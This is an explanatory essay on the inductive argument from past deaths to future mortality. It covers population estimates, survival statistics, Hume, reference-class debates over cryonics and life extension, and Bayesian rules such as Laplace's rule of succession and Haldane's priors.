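# Everyone Before Us Has Died: What That Record Implies About the Future

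## The argument and the record it rests on

A common argument for human mortality is that everyone who lived before us has died, so we will die too. This is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It is the usual reason for believing that "all men are mortal", which has long been a stock premise in logic textbooks. Sceptics also use the argument against radical life extension, which means lengthening human life far beyond the ages now reached, usually by slowing or reversing ageing. A more general form of the argument is the rule of thumb that no one should expect what has never happened.

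### Premises and conclusions

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone who lived before the people now alive has died.
2. The people now alive resemble those earlier people in whatever decides whether a person dies.
3. Therefore the people now alive will die.

People who use the argument usually don't state the second premise, though most of the disagreement is about it. Someone could accept the whole record of past deaths and still doubt the conclusion because they think something about the present is different.

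The conclusion also varies from speaker to speaker. At least four versions are in circulation:

- I will die.
- Everyone now alive will die.
- No one will live much past 122, the greatest age on record.
- No technology will change this.

"I will die" is a safer prediction than "everyone now alive will die." If one person in a million escaped death, any particular person would still have excellent reason to expect to die, but the claim about everyone would be false, with about 8,200 counterexamples. The claim about everyone also covers a longer period. A 90-year-old who expects to die only has to predict the next decade or two of medicine. A child born in 2026 could live into the 2120s on present lifespans, so a prediction about that child has to cover a century.

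Neither of these claims includes a date. If a woman lived to 400 and then drowned, both would still hold, because she too would have died, but the claim that no one lives much past 122 would be false. This matters for the debate over life extension, because a treatment that stopped ageing would not stop people drowning. A sceptic who wants to use the record against such a treatment therefore needs the claim about age, which requires evidence about how old people were when they died. The claim about age implies that everyone now alive will die, and that I will, but neither of those claims implies the claim about age.

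The claim about technology concerns what inventions can do, and past deaths count against an invention only if the people who died could use it. People in ancient Rome, for example, had no drug that slows ageing. This claim could also be false while the first two are true, since an effective treatment that arrived in 2200 would probably come too late for everyone alive today.

### How many people have died

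The usual figure for the size of the record comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of people ever born at about 117 billion as of 2022. The demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub start with two people in 190,000 BCE, take rough population figures at a series of later dates, and assume steady growth between them. They then multiply the population in each period by a birth rate: 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to 1 CE, 60 per 1,000 until 1750, and progressively lower rates down to 17 in 2022. Nearly half of the total, about 55 billion births, falls before 1 CE.

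Most of this is guesswork, as PRB acknowledges, because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human existence. The number of dead is the estimated number of people ever born minus those now living, so it doesn't rely on any data about deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, roughly 109 billion have died, or 93% of everyone ever born.

Estimates of the percentage of people who have died vary less than estimates of how many have ever been born. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives two other calculations from an older set of PRB figures, which put the start of our species only 50,000 years ago. One integrates the population over time, divides by life expectancy in each period, and gives slightly more than 93 billion births. The other, devised by a class of German school pupils, takes simple averages between dates and gives more than 140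 billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, the dead make up 91% of the smaller total and 94% of the larger one.

A stranger feature of the percentage appears when one works it out for earlier dates from PRB's figures:

| Year | Ever born (billions) | Alive (billions) | Share who had died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 55.0 | 0.3 | 99.5% |
| 1900 | 104.5 | 1.7 | 98.4% |
| 1950 | 107.9 | 2.5 | 97.7% |
| 2022 | 117.0 | 8.0 | 93.2% |
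| 2050 (projected) | 120.8 | 9.8 | 91.9% |

The share of all people ever born who have died has been falling for two thousand years, although as far as anyone knows, nobody escaped death in that time. It has fallen because the population has grown, so people who were born recently and are still alive now make up a large part of everyone ever born.

### Censored records

Randall Munroe jokes about this in *Death Rates*, a column on the website of the webcomic xkcd. He says that the global death rate is 100%, because everyone dies, then corrects himself and says that, strictly speaking, the observed rate is about 93%. He adds that the death rate among people who were not members of the Beatles is therefore much higher than the 50% rate among members.

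The joke treats a living person as someone who has avoided death. The two surviving Beatles had only not died yet when Munroe wrote, and nobody knew how long they would live. Statisticians call a record censored when some of its cases have not yet reached their outcome, which is routine in medicine. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, points out that when a study ends, some patients usually have not had the event of interest, such as a relapse or death, so their true time to that event is unknown.

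A small example shows how statisticians deal with this. Take five people. Three have died, at 60, 70 and 80, and two are alive, aged 50 and 90. The share who have died is 60%, which is a poor guide to anyone's prospects. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in such studies, works through the ages one at a time:

- Four of the five reached 60, and one died at that age, so three-quarters got past it.
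- Three reached 70, and two-thirds of them got past it.
- Two reached 80, and half of them got past it.

Multiplying 3/4 by 2/3 by 1/2 gives a one-in-four chance of living past 80. The 50-year-old provides evidence only about the first 50 years of life. The sample gives no estimate beyond age 90 because nobody in it has lived longer than that.

The 8.2 billion people now alive are in the same position as the 50-year-old. Each is evidence that a person can reach a certain age, but not that a person can avoid dying, so Munroe's 7% are not exceptions to the record of deaths.

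### Extinct cohorts

If the figure leaves out the living and counts only completed lives, the death rate is 100% by definition, because a completed life is one that has ended. A person who never died would never be counted. If one person in a million never died, a historian who compiled every completed life would still find only deaths, just as in a world where everyone dies. Longevity researchers guard against a milder version of this problem. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* describes some of its data as truncated, since certain people are in the sample only because they died before a particular age.

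We could tell the two worlds apart by whether whole birth cohorts die out. A birth cohort is everyone born in a given year. Membership is fixed at birth, before anyone knows how long the members will live, so a person who never died would remain a member. Thatcher, Kannisto and Andreev (2002), in *The Survivor Ratio Method for Estimating Numbers at High Ages*, call a cohort extinct when all its members have died. If one person in a million never died, a large cohort would be unlikely to go extinct. PRB estimates that about 104.5 billion people had been born by 1900, so in that world more than 100,000 of them would still be alive, all at least 125 years old.

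As far as anyone can tell, everyone born before 1909 has died. The oldest living person whose age researchers have verified is Ethel Caterham, an Englishwoman born on 21 August 1909. She turned 117 this year, according to ABC News' *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday* (2026), and was still alive in early December. Nabi Tajima of Japan, the last known survivor born before 1901, died in 2018.

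Stated accurately, the argument's first premise is that no one born before 1909 is known to be alive. About 105 billion people were born before then, roughly nine-tenths of everyone ever born. About 12 billion people have been born since 1909, and some 4 billion of them have died, so their record is still incomplete.

The documentary evidence that the old cohorts are extinct is sparse, because almost none of those 105 billion people have a birth or death certificate. Verifying an extreme age depends on documents, so an undocumented person born in 1907 could still be alive. The boundary could therefore be off by a few years, though someone born in 1850 would be much harder to overlook.

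Demographic databases are of limited help here because the usual method for estimating populations at the oldest ages assumes that everyone dies. In 2002 Thatcher and colleagues listed only seven countries, all with population registers, that had reliable counts of the living at very high ages. Elsewhere demographers often use the "method of extinct generations", which Vincent proposed in 1951. They wait for a cohort to die out and then count backwards from the deaths. If 1,000 members died after their 90th birthdays, then 1,000 must have been alive at 90 (the method ignores migration, which is rare at that age). This count would leave out any member who never died.

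Demographers don't always wait for the last death before treating a cohort as extinct. The Human Mortality Database, a standard source of death rates, treats a cohort as extinct once it reaches an age after which the five preceding cohorts averaged no more than half a death each. This rule is sensible for estimating populations, but it assumes that each cohort behaves like its predecessors, which is the second premise of the argument. The independent evidence for extinction comes from population registers and from people who search for the very old and verify their ages.

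### Base rates, hazards and lifespans

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. The base rate of having died is 100% among people born before 1909, so far as anyone knows, and 93% among all people ever born. Both figures come from the same history, but they use different reference classes. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new case to find a base rate.

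Bad data about the chosen class can also mislead. The claim that half of all people who had ever reached 65 were still alive appeared in a 2010 book by the journalist Fred Pearce and again in the *Economist* in 2014. If it were true, the observed death rate for people who reached 65 would have been 50%, the same as for the Beatles. The demographer Miguel Sánchez-Romero and colleagues checked the claim in 2017 and found that the living make up between 5.5% and 9.5% of everyone who ever reached 65, according to Scientific American.

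Forecasters take the outside view when they rely on the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they rely on the details of the case at hand. A doctor who tells a 70-year-old patient how long people of that age usually live is taking the outside view. A doctor who works from the patient's own scans and blood tests is taking the inside view. The argument from past deaths takes a very broad outside view.

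The hazard is the chance of dying in a given year for someone who has lived up to that year. At the most extreme ages it is about one half, according to *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*. The paper's main claim is disputed, but its estimate of the hazard rests on separate data, including data on Italians born in 1904. If the hazard stays at one half after 110, then of 1,024 people who reach that age, about 512 will reach 111 and about one will reach 120. No age is impossible to reach under such a hazard, though very few people would live long past 110.

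A hazard differs from a country's death rate, which mixes people of all ages. Munroe gives the American rate as 8.4 deaths a year per 1,000 people and explains why it has to rise. In a stable population, a rate below 10 per 1,000 would mean that people lived more than a century on average. The American rate is this low only because so many Americans are not yet old.

Life expectancy is the average length of life in a population at given death rates. PRB estimates that for most of human history it was about 10 years at birth. If eight children out of ten die at age one and the other two live to 46, life expectancy is 10, even though nobody died at 10. The low figure does mean that many of the deaths in the record came early in life, long before ageing could have caused them. Those deaths are good evidence that people can die, but weak evidence of how long a person could live if nothing else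 intervened.

Maximum lifespan is the greatest age any person is known to have reached. It is currently 122 years and 164 days, the age at which Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997. The maximum and the average can change independently. For example, a country that halves its infant deaths will raise its life expectancy without extending the life of its oldest citizen.

### The mirror-image argument

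The same reasoning can support the comforting conclusion that humanity will survive the next year because it has survived every year of the past 200,000 or so. People use this argument against predictions of human extinction, much as they use the record of deaths against predictions of radical life extension. The two conclusions are compatible, since a species can persist while all its members die.

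But the records behind them are very different. The record of deaths contains about 105 billion finished cases, while the record of survival contains only our own species, a case that is censored because its end has not been observed. The genus *Homo* offers a larger reference class, but every other species in it has died out, which is evidence against our survival. The record of survival is also limited by who could have kept it, since no human could have lived to record humanity's end.

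## The view that an unbroken record should decide

Some people hold that a record with no exceptions settles what will happen in the future, or at least that anyone who predicts an exception needs evidence strong enough to outweigh it. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in the eighteenth century, using death as one of his examples. A modern version counts failed promises of long life instead of deaths.

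### Hume on uniform experience

John Locke divided all arguments into demonstrative ones, like those of mathematics, and probable ones. David Hume noted in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that this division makes it only probable that all men must die. Hume thought this strayed too far from ordinary speech, so he added a third kind, "proofs", meaning arguments from experience that "leave no room for doubt or opposition". He had already written in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that anyone who called human mortality only probable would "appear ridiculous".

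A proof in this sense rests on experience rather than logical demonstration, and Hume says in the same passage of the *Treatise* that only experience assures us that people must die. A proof differs from a probability in that experience has never pointed the other way. In *Of Miracles*, a later chapter of the *Enquiry*, he weighs mixed evidence by subtracting the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one leave us fairly confident. The record of deaths has no contrary cases to subtract, and Hume says that when experience is uniform, a wise man expects the event "with the last degree of assurance".

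Hume also argues in the chapter that a dead man's return to life would be a miracle, because nobody has observed it "in any age or country". He does not count the sudden death of a man in apparent good health as a miracle, since people have often seen that happen. When someone claims to have seen a dead man return to life, Hume compares the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken with the chance that the event happened. He accepts the report only if its falsehood would be the greater miracle.

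That rule applies to reports of past events. A scientist who predicts that a drug will stop ageing is not reporting one, so there is no witness to doubt. Hume uses another maxim to reason from the past to the future, that things we have not experienced resemble the things we have. This is a general form of the second premise of the argument from past deaths. He knew the maxim could mislead, since he thought an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had "reasoned justly", though the reports were true.

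### Promises of very long life

The people who died had no treatment for ageing, so a sceptic who doubts a new treatment needs a record of attempts rather than deaths. A member of the web forum LessWrong, writing as taw, proposed such a record in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010).

According to taw, things that promise eternal or very long life form a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate". The main target was cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. taw asked readers to either accept a very low probability for cryonics, name a reference class in which it does well, or explain why the outside view fails for questions of this kind.

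The post did not list the class's members, but some are well documented. China's first emperor, Qin Shi Huang, ordered a nationwide search for an elixir of life. China Daily's *Slips reveal emperor's pursuit of immortality* (2017) describes the order and the replies of local governments, which survive on wooden slips from Hunan province. According to Smithsonian Magazine, several officials had to explain that they had found nothing, though those in Langya suggested a herb. The emperor died in 210 BCE, aged about 49.

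On 1 June 1889 Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, an eminent physiologist aged 72, told the Société de Biologie in Paris that he had injected himself with fluid from animal testicles. *Abstracts &c* (1889), a column in a medical journal, quotes him as saying that he could now stand for three hours without fatigue and was fitter for work than ever. According to the editorial *The Brown-Séquard "Elixir"* (1889), other doctors hurried to copy him, and some gave their patients septicaemia by injecting putrid material. In *What the Newer Therapeutic Procedures Have Done for Neurology*, Krauss (1893) counted the method among the medical "sky-rockets", treatments that were acclaimed at first and then failed.

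Serge Voronoff, a surgeon in Paris, revived the idea with grafts. *The Grafting of Glands* (1919) describes about 120 of his experiments on goats, designed to test whether a grafted testicle could supply hormones. In the 1920s he grafted monkey glands into men. Cryonics began in practice in 1967, when enthusiasts froze James Bedford, a retired professor. No one has yet revived a frozen person. More recently, the longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey has claimed, according to Scientific American, that the first person to live 1,000 years is alive today.

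None of these efforts has produced a very long life, so taw's 0% is correct as far as it goes. But the class mixes several kinds of case:

- The emperor wanted exactly what taw describes, and his officials failed to find it.
- Brown-Séquard claimed restored vigour. *Abstracts &c* reported his announcement as "The Elixir of Life", and Loomis (1889), in *Study of Brown-Sequard Theory*, complained that other people had added claims with no basis in anything he had said.
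- Voronoff's goat experiments were about hormones, and it was newspapers that turned them into a story about prolonging human life.
- Cryonics and de Grey's claim are censored cases, since neither has failed yet.

The number of clear failures is therefore smaller than it first appears, although a full list of alchemists would add many more. The strength of the argument also depends on how low a probability the record is supposed to justify. One commenter, who gave cryonics a chance of about 5%, replied that the outside view contradicts such an estimate only if far fewer than 5% of similar forecasts came true, and asked for a dataset. Even if 5% of such promises were sound, twenty in a row would fail about 36% of the time.

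In 1889, though, the crude method came closer to the truth than the careful one, and with less effort. Readers who judged Brown-Séquard's theory on the details had reason to be impressed, and Loomis thought that Brown-Séquard's scientific standing entitled it to respectful consideration. *The Latest Elixir Vitæ* (1889), a mocking editorial from that August, skipped the physiology and grouped him with the alchemists, Ponce de León and Faust. CronoDAS, commenting on taw's post, explained that the crude method can do better because people can produce a good-sounding argument for almost anything, and a non-expert can't tell which arguments are sound. But the same editor might well have mocked a real discovery too.

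### Whether forecasters predict their own rescue

Predictions of immortality may also be motivated by the predictor's own wish to avoid death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had compared public predictions of when people would download their minds into computers with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. The dates matched in every case, according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, whose account appears in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). If so, the predictions are not evidence about what computers will be able to do.

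Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, as Kevin Kelly reports in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Kelly gathered his own set of predictions of the "singularity", the arrival of superhuman AI, which believers expected to make mind downloading possible. Even assuming everyone lives to 100, only half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, a much looser pattern than the one Brooks describes. Kelly still proposed a "Maes–Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, according to which most favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

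Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the same data to compare people's ages with the number of years they expected to wait for AI, and found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive in time to save them, the old would expect it much sooner than the young, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

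Armstrong and Sotala instead found that 34 of 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016) later showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their paper had mislabelled which predictors were experts, but the mistake does not affect these figures.

Both tests are about AI, but Maes was interested in escape from death. As AI Impacts points out, wishful thinking should distort predictions of mind uploading more than predictions of human-level AI, because uploading would save the predictor directly. The pattern could still hold for life extension, though the only evidence for it there is one lost dataset. Even then, it would only be a reason to ignore the predicted dates, because a chemist who badly wants to live can still find a drug that works.

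### Why reference classes work

It is not obvious why the failure of an emperor's herb should be evidence about a modern laboratory. Another LessWrong member, Roko, offered an explanation. Things that share visible features usually share hidden ones too, and the hidden features determine how things turn out. For example, a buyer who knows only a used car's model and age can look up how often such cars break down. This works because those cars also have similar engines, gearboxes and rust.

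The same reasoning explains the method's failures. taw grouped cryonics with religious afterlives and alchemy because all of them promise very long life. Someone else could group it with medical treatments that rest on accepted science, which would make its prospects look better. Roko thought that a simple boundary makes it harder for people to fool themselves, but both boundaries are fairly simple.

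Much of the experimental evidence for the outside view comes from research on the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their theses. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.

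Another experiment in the same paper tested whether thinking about past cases helps. The researchers gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, the second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

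| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did little by itself. Students who also applied it to the task stopped being too optimistic, but their predictions were no more accurate. Their errors were as large as before and now fell about equally in both directions. Predicting from the record alone would have been worse. The students said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished about three days before the one-week deadline and five days before the two-week one. Buehler and colleagues conclude that predictions based only on past habits would have been far too pessimistic.

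These results are about short tasks that the students had done many times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, was taw's most persistent critic, but he had recommended the outside view for such tasks. In *Planning Fallacy* he advised people whose project is "broadly similar" to earlier ones to ask how long those took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own.

### "Nothing ever happens for the first time"

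Yudkowsky accused taw of letting the rule that "on average, nothing ever happens for the first time" override any argument that something new is about to happen. Anyone who had applied that rule to the Wright brothers would have wrongly predicted that their airplane would not fly.

A commenter called patrissimo replied that this picks out only the occasions when something new did happen. Clever people often predict that something amazing will happen, and they are usually wrong. taw added that highly unusual events do occur but are extremely hard to predict reliably, and gave the fall of the Soviet Union as an example.

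Patrissimo's reply is a good reason to doubt a randomly chosen prediction that something will happen for the first time, but not to doubt all such predictions equally. Yudkowsky answered that before anyone had built a flying machine, people could have given it better odds than a perpetual motion machine. If so, they had some basis for their judgment besides the fact that neither had ever existed.

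Another commenter, michaelsullivan, raised a more serious problem, which is that every technology has a 0% success rate until it first works. Before then, either nobody has tried to do what it does or everyone who tried has failed, so taw's argument would have ruled out every invention in history. A run of failures can still suggest that a problem is hard if the attempts were numerous and competent. Most attempts to defeat death were not competent by modern standards, and the people who made them knew almost nothing about why bodies age.

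### Reference class tennis

Anyone could choose a reference class, as taw had. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero, and invited taw to reply in what he called a game of "reference class tennis".

That attempt wasn't very good because, as other commenters pointed out, a person can doubt cryonics and the singularity while expecting the future to be very different from the past. RolfAndreassen made a better one, proposing the class of technologies that let people recover from what doctors would once have considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR. He then criticised his own suggestion because his examples all concern the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone else mentioned people who had drowned in icy water and recovered after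 as much as an hour without air.

RolfAndreassen's class also bears on Hume's example. An eighteenth-century witness who saw a stopped heart restart might have reported that a dead man had come back to life. Experience of death has stayed uniform partly because doctors no longer count such patients as dead.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should settle such questions by picking a reference class. He argued that a forecast 20 years ahead might have a hundred possible reference classes, and that choosing one amounts to assuming the answer. A commenter, Larks, gave counterexamples. In the 1890s people feared that coal would run out, and in the 1960s they feared that food would, yet economic growth continued at about its usual rate. Political parties that seemed to have a permanent hold on power later lost it. In each case someone who ignored the details and looked at other decades would have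 been right.

Yudkowsky accepted that these were good examples, though he said they might be hand-picked, and countered with the examples of nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet. Larks had chosen processes that had already gone through several similar cycles, while Yudkowsky chose developments with no close precedent. A treatment that stopped ageing would belong on Yudkowsky's list.

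### How alike the cases must be

Yudkowsky proposed that the outside view works when there are a dozen or so past cases that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. Christmas shopping meets this condition, because this year's shopping differs from last year's about as much as last year's did from the year before.

Human deaths meet this condition too, as long as no one has a treatment for ageing. A Roman farmer, a medieval nun and a Victorian clerk led very different lives, but their bodies all aged, as do the bodies of everyone alive today. A person with an effective treatment would differ from them in that respect.

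The condition is harder to apply to promises of long life. A herb, an injection of gland extract, a graft and a frozen body have so little in common that almost any new proposal would fit in among them. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's condition is easiest to meet when the members of a class vary widely, but such members share few hidden features and so provide weak evidence about a new one. The comparison therefore has to use features that affect whether a treatment works. For instance, none of the treatments described above had first lengthened the lives of other mammals in controlled trials, so a drug that had done so would differ from all of them in an important way.

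Hume gave a more gradual version of this condition in the *Treatise*. He wrote that past experience loses some of its force when we apply it to cases that do not exactly resemble the old ones, but keeps some as long as any resemblance remains. On this view, nobody has to decide whether a new proposal belongs to the class. The failed elixirs are strong evidence against another herb and weaker evidence against a drug that has worked in animals.

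## The view that the record sets a probability, and how to calculate it

Hume considered human mortality more than probable, so he never gave it a number. Mathematicians began to calculate such numbers soon afterwards. They held that an unbroken record makes a prediction probable, and that anyone can calculate how probable, provided they state what they believed before they saw the record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

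The English minister Thomas Bayes left an unpublished paper when he died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price sent it to the Royal Society. The paper, *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), describes a level table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the place where it stops. They then throw another ball repeatedly, noting which side of the line it lands on each time. The position of the line represents an unknown chance, which is equally likely to have any value.

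Suppose the first n throws all land to the left of the line. The next throw will land to the right only if it goes further right than every earlier one, including the first ball. The first ball, the n throws and the next throw give n + 2 positions, each equally likely to be the furthest right. The chance that the next throw breaks the run is therefore 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the run continues is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

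This is the rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published his own solution in 1774, apparently without knowing Bayes's. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how Laplace later applied it to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Many people have ridiculed him for this, but the rule considers only repetition, and he added straight away that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what causes the days and seasons.

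To find the chance that the next m cases all follow the pattern, multiply the chances for each case in turn: (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With about 109 billion deaths so far and no known exception, the results are:

| Prediction | Chance under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|
| The next person will die | All but 1 in 109 billion |
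| All 8.2 billion people now alive will die | 93% |
| The next trillion people will all die | 10% |

The rule makes "I will die" almost certain and leaves a 7% chance that someone now alive will never die. Using only the 105 billion people born before 1909 still gives a 93% chance that everyone now alive will die.

The 93% probability matches the share of all people ever born who have died. The numbers are so large that the 1s added in the formula hardly matter, and without them the formula is the number of dead divided by the total number of dead and living. Munroe's figure was a joke as a death rate, but on Laplace's assumptions it is the probability that everyone now alive will die.

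Statisticians can use the "rule of three" without assuming beforehand that every probability is equally likely. If something has not happened in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, n cases would pass without the event only about 5% of the time, and even less often at higher rates. For example, a drug that 300 patients have taken without a fatal reaction could still kill one patient in 100.

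For deaths, 3/n is about one in 36 billion. If people escaped death at that rate, there would be a 20% chance that at least one person now alive would escape it. The 20% is an upper limit rather than a best guess, but even 109 billion deaths leave some doubt about whether all 8 billion people now alive will die.

### Price's reply to Hume

According to Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Price forwarded his friend Bayes's paper and wrote about half of it, including all the numerical examples. Stigler says Price wanted to refute Hume on miracles, an aim he hid in 1763 and stated openly in 1767. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) reports evidence that Price gave the essay a different title from the familiar one, and argues that he almost certainly took up the work as a defence against Hume.

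Hume's remark about calling mortality only probable also covered the sunrise. Price replied by imagining a person who has just arrived in the world and knows nothing about nature. This person sees the sun set and has no idea whether it will return. After one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that another is likely. After a million returns, the odds are 2 to the power of a million to one, but Price insisted that no finite number of returns could produce "absolute or physical certainty".

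Zabell explains that Price's enormous odds are for the claim that the sun is more likely than not to rise on a given day. This is much weaker than the claim that it will rise tomorrow, for which Laplace's rule gives odds of only about a million to one.

In 1767 Price calculated that after a million tides there was about an even chance that the probability of the tide failing lay between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 3 million, according to the blog post *Bayesian oddities* (2018). The same calculation for 109 billion deaths gives roughly even odds that the share of people who escape death lies between about 1 in 65 billion and 1 in 330 billion.

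Price was right that counting cases cannot produce certainty, but the remaining doubt about whether any one person will die is far too small to matter in practice. Hume could reasonably have kept saying that he would die, without adding "probably". The same confidence is harder to defend in a claim about billions of people. Price's figures also depend on the assumption that every rate of escape was equally likely at the start, which has a strange consequence.

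### Broad's problem with universal laws

In *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1918), the English philosopher C. D. Broad asked how much a run of cases can support a universal law, such as the law that all crows are black. He began with a bag of counters in which every possible number of white counters, from none to all, is equally likely. If counters are drawn without being put back and each one is white, the chance that the next is white follows Laplace's rule. The chance that all the counters are white is the number drawn plus one, divided by the original total plus one.

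For a law of nature, the bag has to contain every case there will ever be. People have seen only a small fraction of all crows, so the probability that all crows are black is tiny. The probability that all humans die is higher because the sample is unusually large. If 1.1 trillion people ever live, including the 109 billion who have already died, the chance that all of them die is about 10%. If the number of future people has no limit, the chance falls to zero.

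Broad (1920) concluded in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability* that probability theory cannot justify our confidence in laws without a further premise about the world. Without one, he wrote, induction would be "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

Others had found the same result before him. The logician Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that if 100 cases all agree and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). He accepted this, and explained that people expect more because they have other knowledge. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called the result "preposterous", since it meant nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

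The trouble comes from the prior, the probability given to a claim before a particular piece of evidence is counted. In a bag of 1.1 trillion counters, "all white" is one of about 1.1 trillion equally likely possibilities, so it starts with a probability of one in 1.1 trillion. Drawing 109 billion white counters multiplies that probability by about 109 billion, but this raises it only to 10%. Treating every possibility as equally likely looked neutral, but it made the law almost impossible from the start. Zabell points out that in an endless series, the same assumption amounts to certainty that the law is false.

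### Giving the law a prior of its own

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed a solution in papers published between 1919 and 1923. They gave the law a starting probability that did not shrink as the number of possible cases grew. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit them with the idea and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the first concrete version, in 1932.

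The simplest version gives the law a prior of one half and spreads the other half evenly over every rate at which people might die. A record of n deaths without an exception has a probability of 1 if the law is true and 1/(n + 1) if it is false. The second figure is the chance that Bayes's first ball lies further right than all n later throws. The record therefore favours the law by n + 1 to one, which raises its probability from one half to (n + 1)/(n + 2). *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the same result.

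This is the same fraction as Laplace's, but it applies to all future cases instead of only the next one. With 109 billion deaths, the chance that the law is false is about one in 109 billion.

Haldane's formula works for any prior. The deaths are the same in every row of this table:

| Prior for "everyone dies" | Probability after 109 billion deaths | Chance that the next trillion people all die |
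|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | 10% | 19% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 2 | All but 1 in 109 billion | All but about 1 in 120 billion |

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. A person who starts by giving the law even a one-in-a-million chance will end up almost certain of it, while a person who gives it no chance will think it probably fails within the next trillion people. More deaths would not settle their disagreement, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

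The result also depends on which rival hypothesis the law is compared with. Spreading the other half of the probability evenly gives a lot of weight to rates at which a tenth or a half of all people would escape death, and far fewer than 109 billion cases would be enough to reject those. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for rivals that resemble the law more closely. If the rival hypothesis leads us to expect about one exception in 109 billion people, the same record favours the law by only 2 to 1, which would raise a prior of 50% to 67%.

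Broad noted that any number of hypotheses can agree up to a given moment and diverge after it. For example, "everyone dies" and "everyone dies until there is an effective treatment for ageing" both give the record of deaths a probability of 1 in a world without such a treatment. The deaths are therefore no evidence for one over the other, and someone who began at even odds should still be at even odds after 109 billion deaths.

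### Exchangeability

All these calculations treat people as draws from a single bag. Broad doubted this assumption even for crows. Nobody could have seen a crow that had not yet hatched, and people had seen crows only in certain places. He pointed to swans, which turned out not to be white in Australia. Reasoning about crows, he wrote, was like drawing from a bag with a rigid partition between past and future cases that the hand could not get past. If we took this comparison strictly, we could not predict even tomorrow's sunrise from past ones.

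Statisticians now express the issue in terms of exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable when their order or identity makes no difference to the probabilities, so old cases can stand in for new ones. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the idea in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable must reason as if each case had the same unknown chance of being a yes. After enough cases, such a person will normally expect future frequencies to be close to past ones.

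But people have to judge which cases are exchangeable from what they know about them, because the theorem doesn't determine that.

One way to judge whether two people are exchangeable is to imagine swapping them. Suppose that either a Roman farmer or a Victorian clerk lived to 150, and we have to guess which. Neither had a treatment for ageing, so we have little reason to choose one over the other. Now suppose the choice is between the clerk and a woman in 2080 who has taken a drug that halts ageing. Almost everyone would choose the woman. She and the clerk are not exchangeable with respect to very long life, so his death is little evidence of how long she will live.

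No one is known to have had a treatment that halts ageing. With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, which is just its starting assumption. The rule of three gives no limit, since it would mean dividing by zero.

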